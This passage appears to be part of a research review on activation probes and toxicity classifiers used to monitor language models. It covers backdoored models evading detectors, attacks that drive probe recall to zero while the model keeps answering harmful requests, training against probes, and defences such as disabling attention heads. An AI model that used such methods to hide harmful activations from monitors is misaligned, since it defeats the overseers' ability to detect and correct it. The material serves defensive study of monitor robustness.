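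Anomaly detectors can also fail when the attacker has influenced the model's training. Bailey and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model answer harmful requests. When the attacker controlled the training, the backdoored model evaded several kinds of detector at once, even though the defender trained the detectors on the finished model. An attacker who could only add examples to the training data was less successful. More complex triggers were harder to detect, but the model also responded to them less reliably.

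### Training the model to keep harm visible

A developer can also keep the probe fixed and retrain the model. Bailey and colleagues call their version of this obfuscated adversarial training. They trained a linear probe, froze it, and repeatedly searched for inputs that it misclassified. After each search, they adjusted the model's weights so that the probe classified those inputs correctly.

An attack on the ordinary Llama 3 8B took about 10 minutes on one GPU to cut the probe's recall to zero, and the model complied 95% of the time. After the training, the attack took about 10 hours and the model complied 35% of the time, but recall still fell to zero. Ten hours on one GPU would do little to deter a determined attacker.

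A 2026 analysis of two small Llama 3.2 models trained this way also found that the training makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. Each model had six frozen probes. When the attack sought only harmful answers, the probes detected every one. When a weak version of the attack also tried to evade the probes, they detected 22% of the answers from the smaller model and 62% from the larger one. When the attack searched eight times as much, they detected none. The answers were still harmful, averaging 0.81 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 when the attack ignored the probes.

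The analysis also found components inside the models that add a signal along the probes' direction. These components still signalled harm under the strongest attack, but the attack changed the rest of the activation far more. The evidence is thin because the analysis covered only one model of each size and 20 harmful prompts, and included no models that had skipped the training for comparison. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) tried a similar defence on an even smaller model, and a renewed attack still succeeded.

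Two other training methods act on activations without using a probe. Circuit breakers scramble a model's activations on harmful inputs so that it can't write a coherent answer, and latent adversarial training teaches a model to withstand disturbances to its activations. Bailey and colleagues bypassed both defences. On the circuit-breaker model, an attack that wasn't designed to fool probes succeeded 95% of the time and still fooled many of them. The researchers think the attack had to hide the harm from the circuit breakers, which also hid it from the probes. If so, bypassing a model's built-in defence can also defeat an external probe.

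### Training against a toxicity probe

Some researchers use a probe's score as a training signal to make the model less harmful. But the model may learn to lower the score without behaving any better, and the probe would then no longer detect the harm.

Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, using the version of Gemma 3 1B without safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments, and a linear probe scored the activations from each reply. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the lowest-scoring reply over the highest-scoring one. For comparison, they repeated the process with a text classifier ranking the replies.

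Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The table shows the rate after training and the AUC of three kinds of probe: those used in training, those held out from it, and new ones trained on the finished model.

| Replies ranked by | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Probes kept out | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
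| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes still worked after the model was trained against them. Surprisingly, training with the text classifier damaged them more. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to prefer replies with low probe scores creates an incentive to keep the features that the probes detect.

A more direct method gave the model more opportunity to evade the probe. Here the model learned to imitate toxic comments, and the researchers added a penalty to the usual language-modelling loss:

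total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × probability of toxicity according to the probe

This training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. With the penalty, the probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without it, and a new probe reached 0.973.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining a probe restores its accuracy. The penalty experiment supports this, but in the table the new probes did no better than the ones kept out of training, and they did clearly worse after training with the text classifier. All of these results come from single runs, and the toxicity rates are based on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

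AUC can also stay high while detection gets worse in practice. The researchers believe that training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike, which preserves the ranking that AUC measures. A developer who kept the old threshold would then miss more toxic replies.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used larger models that readily answer harmful requests, including a Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour. For a single linear probe with score z, each token of the answer added

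max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss, so the model had to bring every score down to −1 or lower. A further term kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts. With a frozen probe, the model moved its activations across the probe's boundary and went on giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe on the changing model, harmful answers became much rarer. A new probe could then detect harmfulness about as well as one trained on the original model.

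This seems to contradict the 70 rounds in which retraining a probe never stopped the attacker. The results probably differ because an attacker discards every input that fails to produce a harmful answer, while training keeps any change that lowers the probe's score, even if the model then gives harmless answers. Success in training is therefore weak evidence of how well the probe would withstand an attacker.

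The retrained models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as harmless. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A detector that looks for refusal words, as MULI partly does, might get little signal from such a model.

### Asking the model to classify first

A developer can also keep the model's weights unchanged and, before running the probe, add an instruction telling the model to classify the prompt. In David and Fomin's tests, this raised the average AUC on unfamiliar prompt collections, even when the instruction used the meaningless labels "A" and "B".

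The labels matter much more at a low false positive rate. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over the nine collections that contain malicious prompts.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
| Classify as "A" or "B" | 22.5% | 34.4% | 35.3% |
| Classify as "malicious" or "benign" | 50.5% | 34.7% | 42.0% |

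On Llama, the meaningless labels improved the overall ranking but lowered recall at the strict threshold, while the real labels raised that recall by almost 20 percentage points. Both kinds of label helped on Gemma, and neither made much difference on Qwen. David and Fomin warn that recall at a single strict threshold is noisy, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. Even with the real labels, the probes missed about half or more of the malicious prompts.

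To see why the instruction helps, the researchers computed a separate direction for the malicious prompts in each collection. In Gemma, the average cosine between these directions was only 0.18, so a probe trained on some collections would transfer poorly to another. With an instruction to classify, the cosine rose to 0.90. This explanation doesn't fit Llama as well. In Llama, a direction computed from the other collections worked well on a new one even without the instruction, yet its single-token probe gained the most in AUC.

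The method takes little compute because the instruction is only 29 tokens long. The system adds the instruction to a temporary copy of the model's state, so it doesn't affect the answer the user receives. The method also improved most of the probes that pool several tokens.

David and Fomin report no adaptive attack. The user's text comes before the instruction and can influence how the model carries it out, so the instruction may give an attacker a new target.

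### Switching off the parts that attacks exploit

Researchers have also tried to repair toxicity classifiers by removing the components that attacks exploit. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) studied toxicity classifiers built from two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained one version of each on Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, and another on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

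The researchers attacked each classifier with small wording changes and collected the texts it then misclassified. They switched off one attention head at a time to see which heads caused the errors, then disabled the two worst. They compared this with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on deliberately perturbed inputs, and with augmentation, which adds attacked texts to the training data. The table shows accuracy on the attacked texts.

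| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Two heads disabled | 66.0% | 73.1% | 29.1% | 29.8% |
| Adversarial training | 42.7% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Augmentation | 65.8% | 59.1% | 45.3% | 58.9% |

Accuracy in the first row is near zero because the set contains only texts that had fooled the classifier. The attacks succeeded on 33% to 69% of the texts they were tried on.

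Disabling heads worked best on Jigsaw and worst on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga think this is because classifiers trained on Jigsaw depend heavily on one head, while those trained on ToxiGen spread the task over many. Adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw, where RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 69% to 12% after one more pass through the data. Augmentation lowered accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments by 6 to 11 percentage points, whereas disabling heads lowered it by at most 0.6.

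That small drop in accuracy understates how much worse the model becomes at catching toxic text. The disabled heads mainly detect toxicity, and only 7.9% of the ordinary Jigsaw comments are toxic, so disabling the heads barely affects overall accuracy. When the researchers varied the share of toxic comments for RoBERTa, the drop grew from 1.7 percentage points with 10% toxic comments to 36.9 with 90%. These figures imply that disabling the heads lowered recall on toxic comments by roughly 40 points.

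The gains on attacked Jigsaw texts have a similar explanation. The attack on BERT started from 7,400 comments, 583 of them toxic, and succeeded on 5,026 of the 7,400. At least 88% of those successes must therefore be harmless comments that BERT wrongly called toxic. Disabling a toxicity detector corrects many of these errors, but it doesn't help catch toxic text that evades the classifier, and probably lets more of it through.

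Furniturewala and Zubiaga extended the method to Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. Disabling one of its 1,024 heads raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen texts by 37.3 percentage points. They did not measure the effect on ordinary text, so the guard may have lost recall as well.

For the four smaller classifiers, the researchers identified heads using half of the attacked texts, and those heads worked equally well on the other half, so the choice of heads didn't depend on particular examples. But both halves came from attacks on the original classifiers, and the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could defeat the repaired versions by exploiting other heads.
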